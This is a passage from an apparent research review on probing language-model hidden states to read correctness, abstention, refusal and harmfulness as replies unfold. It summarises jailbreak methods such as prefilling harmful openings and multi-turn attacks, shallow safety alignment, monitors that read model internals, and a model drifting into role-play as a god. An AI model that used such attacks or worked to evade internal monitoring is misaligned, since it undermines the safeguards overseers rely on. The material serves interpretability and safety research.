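The AUROC of 0.8 may be inflated, though. False spans often begin with a name or a number, where a model has many options even when it gets the fact right, and the comparison group includes every ordinary word in the response. A fairer test would compare the first tokens of false claims with the first tokens of true ones. Detection also varied widely between responses. Snel and Oh used only output probabilities, so their experiment does not show whether the signal in the hidden states fades as quickly.

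### Correctness over longer answers

Reasoning models can generate hundreds of tokens on one question, which lets researchers apply a probe throughout the trace. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four thinking tokens. The probe's performance then declined gradually as the trace got longer.

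Most of that decline came from a change in the sample. Short traces drop out as the position increases, so the number of examples fell from 1,500 at token 4 to 566 at token 512, and the problems that remained were harder. Among problems of similar difficulty, accuracy hardly changed with position. The sample can change in the same way in any study that counts tokens from the start and includes replies of different lengths. Measuring position as a percentage of the trace avoids this.

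In other experiments, correctness becomes easier to read as the model writes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. For replies that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, a baseline that included the end-of-prompt state predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.709, and adding hidden states from the start of the reply raised this to 0.758. *HARISSA* (2026) compared the hidden states before and after the answer. The later state predicted correctness better, which makes sense because it can also reflect the answer the model gave.

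A probe at position zero may also detect little more than which questions are hard. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, length and any year it mentioned. For Qwen3-1.7B on a new set of 784 questions, the correctness probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. For Llama 3.2 3B on two established trivia sets, it was 21 to 25 points more accurate. Hidden states therefore add much more to the question text in some models than in others, and Kazei found that model size did not explain the difference.

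### Abstention before the first token

First-token confidence is a poor guide to abstention, because a model can assign a high probability to starting its reply with "I don't know". Kazei found that the abstentions of Qwen3-1.7B were among its most confident outputs. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a hidden-state probe beat first-token entropy once the comparison included questions the models abstained on, but entropy was better at distinguishing uncertain errors from confident ones.

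Ashok and May asked Llama 3.1-8B to reason aloud about a question and then answer or abstain. They used a probe at position zero, the last prompt token, to predict whether it would abstain. The probe made a prediction only when its score passed a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 90 percent of the probe's predictions on separate validation data were right. The probe made a prediction for 15 percent of the questions in one dataset and 44 percent in another, SelfAware, and over 90 percent of those predictions matched what the model did. For refusals of malicious requests, it made a prediction 83 percent of the time. Abstention was therefore harder to predict confidently than refusal, at least on these prompts.

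Across all the tasks, the probes were slightly less accurate when the model went on to write a longer reply (a correlation of about −0.06). This is weak evidence that a judgment is harder to forecast when more text comes before it. It doesn't show how accuracy changes during generation, because all of the readings come from position zero.

Other studies label each prompt by whether its question can be answered. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models of 8 to 31 billion parameters on mathematics problems with missing information, passages that lacked the answer, and questions nobody can answer. Probes at the last prompt token had average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 when trained and tested on the same dataset. A classifier based only on word frequencies did far worse on the mathematics and passage questions, so those probes were using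 more than vocabulary. On SelfAware, however, that classifier reached 0.94. Some of Ashok and May's confident predictions on that dataset may come from the way people phrase unanswerable questions.

These probes did not transfer well to conversations in which a user revealed a task's details one turn at a time. In three of the four models tested, probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers where they had worked best. A score well below 0.5 means the direction had partly reversed. New probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, so the information was still readable, but a classifier given only the user's words did as well.

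*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical gate of this kind for systems that turn questions into database queries, where a plausible but wrong query can run without an error message. A small neural network reads the model's hidden states over the whole prompt, including the database description, and blocks unanswerable questions before the model writes any code. Its average F1 score on four test sets, which combines the share of blocked questions that are truly unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions it blocks, was 88.5 percent with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The best earlier detectors scored about 83 and 85 percent.

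### What the probe reads at position zero

Kazei's main experiment compared abstentions, which he calls refusals, with made-up answers. Qwen3-1.7B abstained 147 times and gave 402 wrong answers. A probe on the last layer at position zero separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944, and its accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the best text-only classifier. The margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which was within the variation between test runs.

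Qwen abstained only on questions about events after its training data ended, so a probe could do well by detecting recent dates. When Kazei compared abstentions only with wrong answers to the same kind of question, the margin was still 9.6 points.

He then converted the probe's direction into scores for output tokens, using the same final step the model uses to choose its next word. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". Qwen almost always begins an abstention with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe was largely detecting that the model was about to write "As".

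Steering supported this interpretation. Kazei took questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed the hidden state at the last prompt token towards abstention. With a strong push, 97 percent of the replies began with a hedging phrase, but only 30 percent were abstentions. The rest hedged and then answered. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, produced about the same share of abstentions. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most abstentions into wrong answers, which shows that the opening affects the outcome but doesn't determine it.

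A probe like this might peak at position zero because the last layer has to prepare the next word. Once the model has written "As of", the direction found at position zero may no longer be useful, even if the model is still going to abstain. Kazei read hidden states only at position zero, so he did not test this. A direction from an earlier layer might stay useful for longer, since the last layer is the closest to the choice of token.

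### Unanswerability along a thinking trace

Few studies measure abstention position by position. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers gave five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters mathematics problems, some of which lacked necessary information or were flawed in other ways. They trained probes on attention outputs from random points in the thinking traces to predict whether the problem was answerable. The probes' accuracy rose steadily along the trace and exceeded 80 percent by the end for most models.

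The rising curve doesn't show how readable the signal is at each token, because Liu and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over all the tokens so far, and averaging reduces noise. In the noisier version of the earlier worked example, averaging four scores with independent noise would halve the standard deviation and raise the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.92, even though no single token would be easier to read. Scores from neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. The curve could therefore rise whether the signal at each token rises, stays flat or falls somewhat.

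The models' decisions also often did not match whether a problem was answerable. They abstained on only 17 to 54 percent of the unanswerable problems. Some failures were traces that repeated themselves until they hit the token limit. When Liu and colleagues interrupted these traces and asked for an immediate answer, more than half produced a correct abstention at some point. Using the probe to trigger a prompt that encouraged abstention raised the abstention rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 17 to 61 percent. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found no such benefit in Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, whose abstention accuracy was 79 percent with or without the probe. That model already had instructions to stop when information was missing, so there was less for the probe to improve.

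In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-8B would choose to speak or stay silent after reading part of a group conversation. This choice depends on whether a comment would help, not on what the model knows. Before the model began thinking, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier given only the text. After the thinking ended, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. For a version of the model that they had trained to decide without thinking, the AUROC was 0.997 at the end of the prompt.

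When a decision becomes readable thus seems to depend on whether the model works it out in writing. In the same experiment, the kind of comment the conversation called for, such as a factual correction or a definition, was easiest to read before the thinking began and became harder to read as it went on. One judgment can therefore become easier to read while another becomes harder to read from the same hidden states.

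The high score at the end should be interpreted with some caution, because by then the trace may have stated the decision in words. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows a related problem with probes for a model's final answer. When the reasoning was about to mention a candidate answer, probes in two model families recovered that candidate far more accurately than the answer the model eventually gave. In another model and task, the final answer was easier to recover. A peak late in a trace, like one at position zero, may therefore reflect the next few words more than the final decision.

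## Is the information lost, or only harder to read?

When a probe does worse at token 200 than at position zero, the hidden state there may carry less of the judgment, or may carry it in a form the probe misses. Either way, the model might still recover the judgment by attending to earlier tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested this for harmful content by interrupting replies, inserting tokens and reading the hidden states of those tokens.

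### Reading from an inserted header

Chat formats place a short, fixed sequence of tokens, called the assistant header, between the user's message and the reply. In Llama 3.1, it consists of markers that end the user's turn and open the header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a blank line. Safety training teaches models to refuse right after these tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that evidence of harm therefore collects at the header, wherever it appears in a reply.

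They gathered 22,000 harmless replies and 11,000 harmful ones, cut them off at 500 tokens, and sampled each reply at 20 points, one every 25 tokens. At each point, they took the hidden state at the last token of the reply so far. They also temporarily added the header and took the hidden state, from the same layer, at one of its tokens, such as the word "assistant". They trained a linear probe on each kind of state to tell harmful replies from harmless ones.

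The header probes were more than 99.5 percent accurate on held-out replies, compared with 67 percent for always answering "harmless". This accuracy held across several model families and sizes, up to gpt-oss-120b, which is much larger than most models in this literature. Probes on the last token of the reply were substantially less accurate in every family.

The evidence about depth is weaker. Zhang and colleagues took hidden states from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Right after the prompt, harmful and harmless examples overlapped. Deeper into the reply, the header states separated into clear groups, while the states at ordinary tokens became more mixed. The accuracy shown for each depth comes from a classifier trained on the two-dimensional points, which lose most of the information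 in the original 4,096-number vectors. A probe on the full vectors could still separate harmful from harmless examples where they overlap in the plot. The 99.5 percent figure comes from full vectors, but it pools all depths.

The header may work so much better because it marks the start of a new turn, which is when the model would normally decide whether to refuse. With 500 tokens of harmful text already in its reply, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in at most 1.3 percent of cases. After an inserted header, it refused in 79 to 94 percent, depending on the test set. The header is also the same every time, which could reduce noise from differences in wording, but so is an inserted newline, and that gave a far weaker signal.

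So the header probe may partly detect a refusal that the header itself triggers. It must also detect something else, because in a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the header was less effective at producing refusals, but the probe still caught nearly all the harmful text.

A more worrying possibility is that the probe detects who wrote a reply. One fine-tuned GPT model wrote all the harmful replies, and the harmless ones came from two other collections. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that language models represent a text's authorship in a form that probes can read. Two results make this unlikely to be the main explanation. The same probe, without retraining, flagged at most 1.8 percent of Gemma 2 9B's replies on each of eight harmless test sets. It also cut the success rate of four jailbreak methods from over 50 percent to 2 percent when Gemma itself was writing the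 replies. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text would show how much the hidden states add.

### Harmful text and a coming refusal

The overlap at position zero need not contradict the refusal studies, in which probes already do well there, because the labels are different. Ri and colleagues label what the model goes on to do, while Zhang and colleagues label the content of a reply, which does not yet exist at position zero. Since the tested model did not write the training replies, its state before the reply could only reflect the request, and half of the harmless examples came from a collection built around jailbreak-style prompts. As the reply grows, the header has more harmful text to attend to, so we should expect better separation. That improvement is little evidence of whether a decision to refuse, made at position zero, stays readable.

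Within a few tokens, a model's hidden state can shift from mainly reflecting whether a request is harmful to mainly reflecting whether the model will refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden state for an accepted harmful request tended to be closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, it tended to be closer to those for other accepted requests. They also found that models refused far less often without the template tokens after the instruction, which suggests that part of the decision forms at those tokens. A researcher who moves the reading point by a few tokens may therefore measure a different judgment.

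They supported this with a steering experiment. They added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same steering makes a model refuse an ordinary request.

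Harm can also become readable in ordinary reply tokens, without a header. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. At the prompt, one kind suppressed the refusal signal, another the harmfulness signal, and the third both. They then computed new directions from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of replies. Replies to two kinds of jailbreak looked like ordinary harmful replies along these directions. Replies to the other kind showed a weaker signal that still distinguished them from harmless replies.

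This limits the claim that ordinary tokens become entangled, but doesn't refute it. Averaging over 32 tokens cancels much of the variation in wording, and Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of reply at the token where its signal peaked. Monitoring a single arbitrary token would be harder.

### How a measurement can produce a decline

A probe trained at one position can fail at another even if the information is still there. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras it scored false answers as more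 factual than true ones.

The model's own answers also changed. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent. The reversal therefore matched a change in behaviour, which Lampinen and colleagues interpret as role-play. They found a weaker effect in the 12-billion-parameter version and little change in the 4-billion-parameter one, so reused probes may fail more often on large models than the many studies of small ones suggest.

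An AUROC far below 0.5 is a sign that information remains, since reversing the scores would raise it far above 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an extreme example. The prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to detect the true bit in conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same hidden states.

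With allies, the true bit and the correct move in the game are the same, so the first probe could have learned either. With rivals, they are opposites. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the two labels, but the true bit was clearly still readable. The refusal probe that Yin and colleagues used could similarly have learned either harmfulness or refusal.

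Word choice is another source of apparent decline. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) examines its effect using small differences in rounding. Changing how many requests a graphics processor handles at once slightly changes the rounding in a model's calculations, which sometimes changes the next token. With a common 16-bit number format, two runs on the same prompt had different tokens at position 20 in a quarter of cases. Khatri's probes predicted properties of the prompt, such as whether a film review was positive, so the right answer was the same in both runs. The probe's prediction changed in at most 0.15 percent of cases when the generated tokens matched, compared with 12.9 percent when they differed.

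Differences in wording can therefore add noise to a probe's scores and lower its AUROC even when the signal hasn't changed, as in the earlier worked example. With enough examples, a newly trained probe can avoid some of this noise by giving less weight to dimensions that mostly reflect the current word, but a Fisher ratio computed over all dimensions can't. Thinking traces mostly open with the same few words and probably often end on punctuation, so wording may vary less at the ends than in the middle. This could explain part of the U-shaped refusal curve.

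Measuring position as a percentage of reply length can also distort the results. Suppose readability drops sharply at token 50 of every reply. That is halfway through a 100-token reply but only 5 percent of the way through a 1,000-token reply, so averaging over replies of many lengths turns the sharp drop into a gentle slope. If refusals are also shorter than compliant replies, the two groups are at different distances from the prompt when compared at the same percentage, and a probe might separate them partly by that distance.

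Counting tokens from the start avoids this, but short replies then drop out at later positions, as they did in the mathematics experiment described earlier. Researchers can check whether this affects the result by repeating the analysis on only the replies that reach the last position.

### Reading the word the model has just written

A probe can also score well by reading the model's output. Zhou (2026) found this in *FearCaut-Qwen*, a study of how the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B rates earthquake damage to buildings. In a preliminary step, the model chose which of four emotion labels fitted a picture, and Zhou trained probes at each layer to predict the picture's label.

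At layer 0, before attention has added information from other positions, a hidden state depends only on its own token. The last prompt token was the same for every picture, so the probe's balanced accuracy there was 0.250, exactly chance for four classes. At the first answer token, it was 0.661. Information about the picture could reach that hidden state only through the answer the model had just given, so the probe's higher accuracy came from the answer itself.

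In a study of refusal, the same effect could create a false peak. A probe might do very well at the token "sorry" and worse a few tokens later, when the model is writing words that could appear in any reply. The curve would fall even though the decision had not changed. The effect can also hide a real decline if the reply keeps repeating words that reveal the decision.

Probing layer 0 is therefore an easy check, since any score above chance there must come from the token itself. An inserted header always passes because its tokens are the same for every example. The check does not catch a probe that detects the word the model is about to write, as Kazei's abstention probe did with "As", because that information builds up in the later layers.

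### Retraining the probe

Training a new probe at each position should remove any decline that comes only from reusing an old one. In Khatri's experiment, the decline remained. Separately trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the sentiment of a review with 87.4 percent accuracy at the last prompt token, 83.5 percent at the fifth generated token, 79.2 percent at the tenth and 75.4 percent at the twentieth. Sentiment therefore became harder to read from single hidden states. But sentiment is a property of the prompt, and this was a base model continuing raw text, a task that did not particularly require keeping track of it. A refusal decision might behave differently because the model needs it to write the reply.

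Retraining can itself also create differences. Jayabahu varied the instructions given to Llama-3.1-8B in 14 ways. Probes retrained for each variant had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single probe trained on a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the reused one 0.986, although both were perfect on new conversations with allies. Studies should therefore report results for both retrained and reused probes.

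Neuroscientists test every probe, which they call a decoder, at every time point. Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, recorded the brain activity of 35 skilled typists. Decoders trained at successive moments could identify a letter over a period of 1.1 seconds, but a decoder trained at the moment of the keystroke worked for only about 280 milliseconds. The information lasted, but the pattern that carried it kept changing. If refusal behaved like this during generation, a probe trained at any position would do well there but soon fail at later positions.

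Probes need to be tested both from earlier to later stages and from later to earlier ones, because a probe can transfer badly even when the direction it reads hasn't moved. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studied a model that runs through its layers four times. On the fourth pass, probes trained on the first pass did much worse than probes trained on the fourth. On the first pass, the two sets of probes did about equally well. The likely explanation is that both passes use much the same direction, but the signal is weak in the first, so a probe trained there gives a noisy estimate of that direction.

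When the representation has moved, it may be possible to map it back. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that old probes stopped working as a model continued training. In all nine cases, a linear map with a constant shift, fitted on matched hidden states from before and after the further training, restored their accuracy. Rotation alone fixed only about half the problem. Fitting a similar map from token 200 back to position zero would test whether the same thing happens during generation.

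If new probes fail too, the information is no longer linearly readable at that position. It could still be there in a nonlinear form, or the model could get it from another position.

### Other controls

Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline shows whether the probe adds information beyond the text. At each position, the baseline should see the prompt and the reply so far, because a classifier that sees only the prompt can't detect when the reply has already revealed the decision. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, shows why this comparison is needed. Deception probes often raised false alarms on sarcasm and on tasks where the model only had to translate or recite someone else's deceptive line.

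*Telling FIBS* (2026) designs its test so that the transcript can't reveal the label, which is whether an answer contradicts the model's usual one. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if the model gives the same answer every time. They then add a hint that makes the model switch to another answer. A similar test for refusal could use prompts that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with, and compare the replies before their wording reveals the outcome.

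Xiang measures the prompt's trace using fixed continuations, which remove differences in wording because the same text follows every request. The text isn't what the model would have written, which could distort the result, but a finding by Lampinen and colleagues makes this somewhat less worrying. Their probe reversed in much the same way whether they replayed a conversation about consciousness from another model or let Gemma write its own side. A more serious limitation is that a fixed text can't show how the model normally turns a decision into words.

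Researchers can also question the model partway through a reply by inserting a question or a header. The header results show that a model can still tell harmful text from harmless text hundreds of tokens into a reply. But the hidden states at ordinary tokens may not have encoded this judgment, because the model can compute it afresh at the inserted token, which can attend to all the earlier text. In one example that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues examined in Gemma 2, internal features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful reply and became active at the inserted header. This is consistent with the model forming the judgment again when prompted, though one example can't establish this.

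One could apply this to refusal by placing the same neutral text after requests a model would refuse and requests it would grant, then training new probes at ordinary tokens and at an inserted header. Suppose that after 200 tokens the ordinary-token probe's AUROC has fallen to 0.6 while the header probe's is still 0.95. The decision would then be recoverable from the context, even though it was mostly no longer readable from the current hidden state. If both had fallen to 0.6, the neutral text might have changed what the model would do next. Generating replies from that point would show whether it still refuses.

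## Does the signal fade because the model has already committed?

If a chat model opens its reply with "I'm sorry, but I can't", almost every continuation is a refusal. Those words stay in the context, where every later token can attend to them, so the model can finish the refusal even if its current hidden state no longer encodes the decision in a readable form. On this account, the signal fades because the decision is now in the text and the hidden state doesn't need to keep encoding it.

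This explains why a fade would be harmless, but not fully why it would happen, because a hidden state could still represent the decision even if it didn't have to. Something would also have to displace or mask the signal, such as the content of the next sentence.

### What the explanation predicts

If the signal fades because the model has already committed, different continuations of the text from the point where it fades should lead to the same decision. If they lead to different decisions, the fade must have another cause.

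Disagreement has to shrink on average as the reply grows, so the useful evidence is when it shrinks compared with when the signal fades. Let p be the probability of refusal given the text so far. Each new token can move p up or down, but the average of its possible new values, weighted by how likely each token is, equals the old value. The average of p(1 − p), which measures how open the outcome is, can therefore never rise from one token to the next. For example, suppose the model refuses a prompt half the time, so that p(1 − p) is 0.25. If the first sentence raises p to 0.9 in half the replies and lowers it to 0.1 in the other half, the average drops to 0.09. This would happen however the hidden states encoded the decision.

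The explanation also predicts that the signal will peak near the words that settle the outcome. In a chat model, the peak should be at the start of the reply. In a reasoning model, it could be anywhere in the thinking trace. In a model trained to write its decision on a separate line, it should be at that line.

Once the model has committed, changing a single hidden state should have little effect, because later tokens can still attend to the opening words. Changing those words should have a much larger effect. In an experiment described earlier, steering reversed more refusals when researchers deleted the model's thinking trace than when they kept it, which fits this prediction.

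### Shallow alignment

The idea comes from research on jailbreaks. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes a model's first few output tokens. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1 percent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then tested the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, and started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent, and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for the base version of Gemma-7B. Without this opening, both models would have answered most of the requests, so their hidden states at position zero are very unlikely to have encoded a coming refusal. The five added words were enough to make them refuse, which is good evidence that text alone can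 determine the decision.

To find out where the chat and base models differ, Qi and colleagues computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each token of a reply:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

Here P(v) is the chat model's probability that the next token is v, and Q(v) is the base model's. Both models read the same request and the same reply up to that point. The divergence is zero if they give identical probabilities. Suppose that at the first token the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.99. If at a later token the chat model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the base model gives each 0.5, the divergence is only 0.02.

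This test used harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

This curve compares the outputs of two models on text that the chat model would rarely write. It doesn't use their hidden states, so its decline is not a decline in readability. A low divergence at token 50 means that the chat model, once it is partway through a harmful answer, continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by supplying the beginnings of harmful answers and finding that the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50 percent as they supplied more tokens. The model's internals may still represent the harm at that depth, as the inserted-header experiments showed.

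Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to training. Human-written example replies rarely start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, almost none of those start harmfully. Training therefore seldom corrects what the model does after a harmful start. When the researchers added examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, the divergence extended deeper into the reply and the model often resisted attacks better.

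### Moving the decision

If training determines where a model commits, developers should be able to move that point. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write two lines before each reply, one assessing the user's intent and the next stating a decision, such as COMPLY or REFUSE. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the model when its decision correctly reflected whether the conversation was harmful or benign and a reply followed.

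Ma and colleagues then compared each trained model with an untrained copy given the same instructions. The divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and gradually disappeared afterwards. This suggests that the early peak in ordinary chat models also comes from training.

However, the researchers scored both models on a fixed reply that the original model had written without the two-line instructions, so there was no reason for it to contain an assessment or a decision. They took the position of the decision from separate replies written by the trained model. The peak is therefore at the position where a decision would normally appear, and the later convergence can't be caused by the model having written one.

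Ma and colleagues' intervention experiment is more informative. In the final turn of 104 multi-turn attacks, they replaced the model's assessment and decision with their own and let it write only the reply. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained models safe in every case, while forcing COMPLY made them far less safe. We'd expect both results if the written decision controls the reply.

When forced to comply, the trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones, and one version of the trained Llama model was about as safe as when it chose its own label. The written decision did not fully determine how safe the trained models' replies were, because training had also changed how they wrote the reply after it.

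A refusal that the model would stick to when generating on its own can still be easy for an attacker to overturn. When the researchers forced REFUSE and then added the first few tokens of a harmful reply, the untrained models lost most of their protection. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually, but the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than its untrained copy.

*ShallowDefend* measures output probabilities and behaviour, not readability. One could test whether readability also peaks at the decision by training a probe at each token of the model's own assessment, decision and reply.

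### Where resampling places commitment

Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence resampling measures commitment more directly, but its results depend on how they chose the prompts. They scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. They selected only prompts for which the standard deviation of the scores was at least 0.43 across all replies but averaged at most 0.03 among replies that shared a thinking trace.

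Suppose every score is either 0 or 1 and all five answers from the same trace agree. If four traces lead to refusal and one to compliance, the standard deviation is 0.40, which is too low for the rule to select the prompt. A three-to-two split gives 0.49, which is high enough. The rule therefore selects prompts on which the model is close to evenly divided before it starts thinking and almost fully decided once it finishes.

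On such prompts, disagreement has to start high and end low, so only the position where it drops can vary. The selection also excludes every prompt whose outcome is settled at position zero. The results therefore show when the model commits on prompts where its thinking affects the outcome, but not how common those prompts are.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also took opening sentences that had settled the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gave them to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model. On the identity-theft request, the Qwen-based model's compliance score was 1.00 with the opening that had led the Llama-based model to comply and 0.13 with the opening that had led it to refuse. The two models may have learned the same associations between opening phrases and outcomes from their teacher.

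GPT-OSS-20B committed more gradually. OpenAI had trained it to reason about safety policies in its thinking trace, while the two distilled models have no documented safety-specific training. This fits the idea that training determines where a model commits, but the models also differ in size, architecture and much else.

These prompts would be a good test of the commitment explanation. Under that explanation, a probe retrained after each sentence should improve until the outcome is settled and only then get worse. If the probe got worse earlier, commitment could not be the cause.

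### Commitment before the written answer

Resampling requires many continuations from each point in the reply. It also fails when the model always picks its most likely token, because every continuation then repeats the original reply. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers.

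They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to write five lines, the last of which was "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

P(yes) is the total probability the model gives to the chosen wordings of "yes" coming next, and P(no) is the same for "no". Both can be tiny, since the model may be in the middle of another line. If P(yes) is 0.008 and P(no) is 0.001, δ is log 8, or about 2.08, and "yes" has 89 percent of their combined probability.

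Zhang and colleagues define answer onset as the first token at which a program can extract the answer from the text. Commitment time is the first token before onset at which the eventual answer is ahead with |δ| of at least 2 (about 88 percent to 12 percent) and then stays ahead until onset. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and onset.

On the parity task, onset came after 43 tokens on average, and the mean lead was 17 tokens. The mean lead was also 17 when the answers were "affirmative" and "negative", and it was 20 when the researchers reworded the prompt. When the task was to decide whether one sum was larger than another, onset came after about 37 tokens and the mean lead was 31, so the model had typically committed after five or six tokens. All the replies in the three parity conditions met the definition of commitment, as did 97 percent of those in the sum comparison.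 In a replication with stricter formatting, the lead was shorter but still positive.

The measure tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the comparison task, 16 percent of the answers were wrong, and in eight of the wrong replies the model had committed to its answer by 19 tokens before onset, on average.

During a positive lead, the answer may already be in the text as well as in the hidden state. If an earlier line gives the sum as 24, a reader can tell its parity even though the program can't extract a verdict yet. The definition also applies only in retrospect, because it takes the finished reply to confirm that the preference never flipped. Zhang and colleagues found that simple rules applied during generation could stop too early, though calibrated rules worked in their controlled tasks.

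The experiment ends at onset, so it can't show whether the signal fades once the answer is in the text. It does show that a model can be well into a reply before it commits to an answer, when it has something to work out.

### A readable answer is not a decision

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tracks a signal past the point where the model writes its answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved logic puzzles with several candidate answers, explaining its reasoning before giving a conclusion. The study used a small classifier to predict the final answer from one last-layer hidden state at a time, taken from around the answer's first mention in the conclusion. Guessing would be right about 18 percent of the time.

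| Position relative to the answer's first mention in the conclusion | Final answer recovered |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 0.182 |
| 4 tokens before | 0.393 |
| 1 token before | 0.857 |
| 2 tokens after | 0.389 |

The signal peaks just before the decisive words and falls rapidly once they are in the text, as the commitment explanation predicts. But a late peak may reflect the next few words more than a decision.

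The researchers separated the two possibilities by testing positions where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At these positions, the classifier recovered the next name 96.6 percent of the time. A second classifier, trained to recover the final answer from the same hidden states, was right only 22.1 percent of the time.

An exploratory test replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another candidate's name, at layer 20. The model then wrote the second name in 70 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent with no replacement. This fits the prediction about late interventions, since the model could still use the puzzle and the rest of its reasoning to reach the right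 answer.

When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions after thinking, however, its final answer was easier to recover than the next option it would mention. Among questions measured both before and after the final option was first mentioned, accuracy rose from 73.1 percent before the mention to 90.0 percent after it. The classifier in this test could combine hidden states from the whole text so far, whereas the one in the table saw a single state. A classifier that can use earlier positions should stay accurate after the answer appears, even if the current state stops encoding it. The difference between the two results is therefore what we would expect if the text held the decision once the answer was written, although the model and the task also differed.

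Early commitment and the words the model is about to write could together explain the U-shaped refusal curve. The outcome is mostly settled a fifth of the way through the trace, as measured by continuation variance, so the hidden states in the middle may represent it less strongly. At the end, the model is about to write the first words of a refusal or an answer, and the hidden states for the two outcomes separate again.

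But prompt properties that involve no decision, such as the sentiment of a film review or the harmfulness of a request, also became harder to read in experiments described earlier. A signal can therefore fade without the model committing to a decision, and the refusal signal could fade for the same reason those properties became harder to read.

A signal can also stay readable without controlling the outcome. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes to read the carries in addition problems from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The probes worked about as well at the end of the prompt as two thirds of the way through the written reasoning. Dalton then tried to change a carry by copying hidden states from a matched problem. In 64 test pairs, this never produced the complete answer that the new carry implied. A second method, which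 learned what part of the hidden state to swap, succeeded in 12.5 percent of cases. The interventions may have targeted the wrong places, but the results do not support the assumption that the model uses the carry the probes read.

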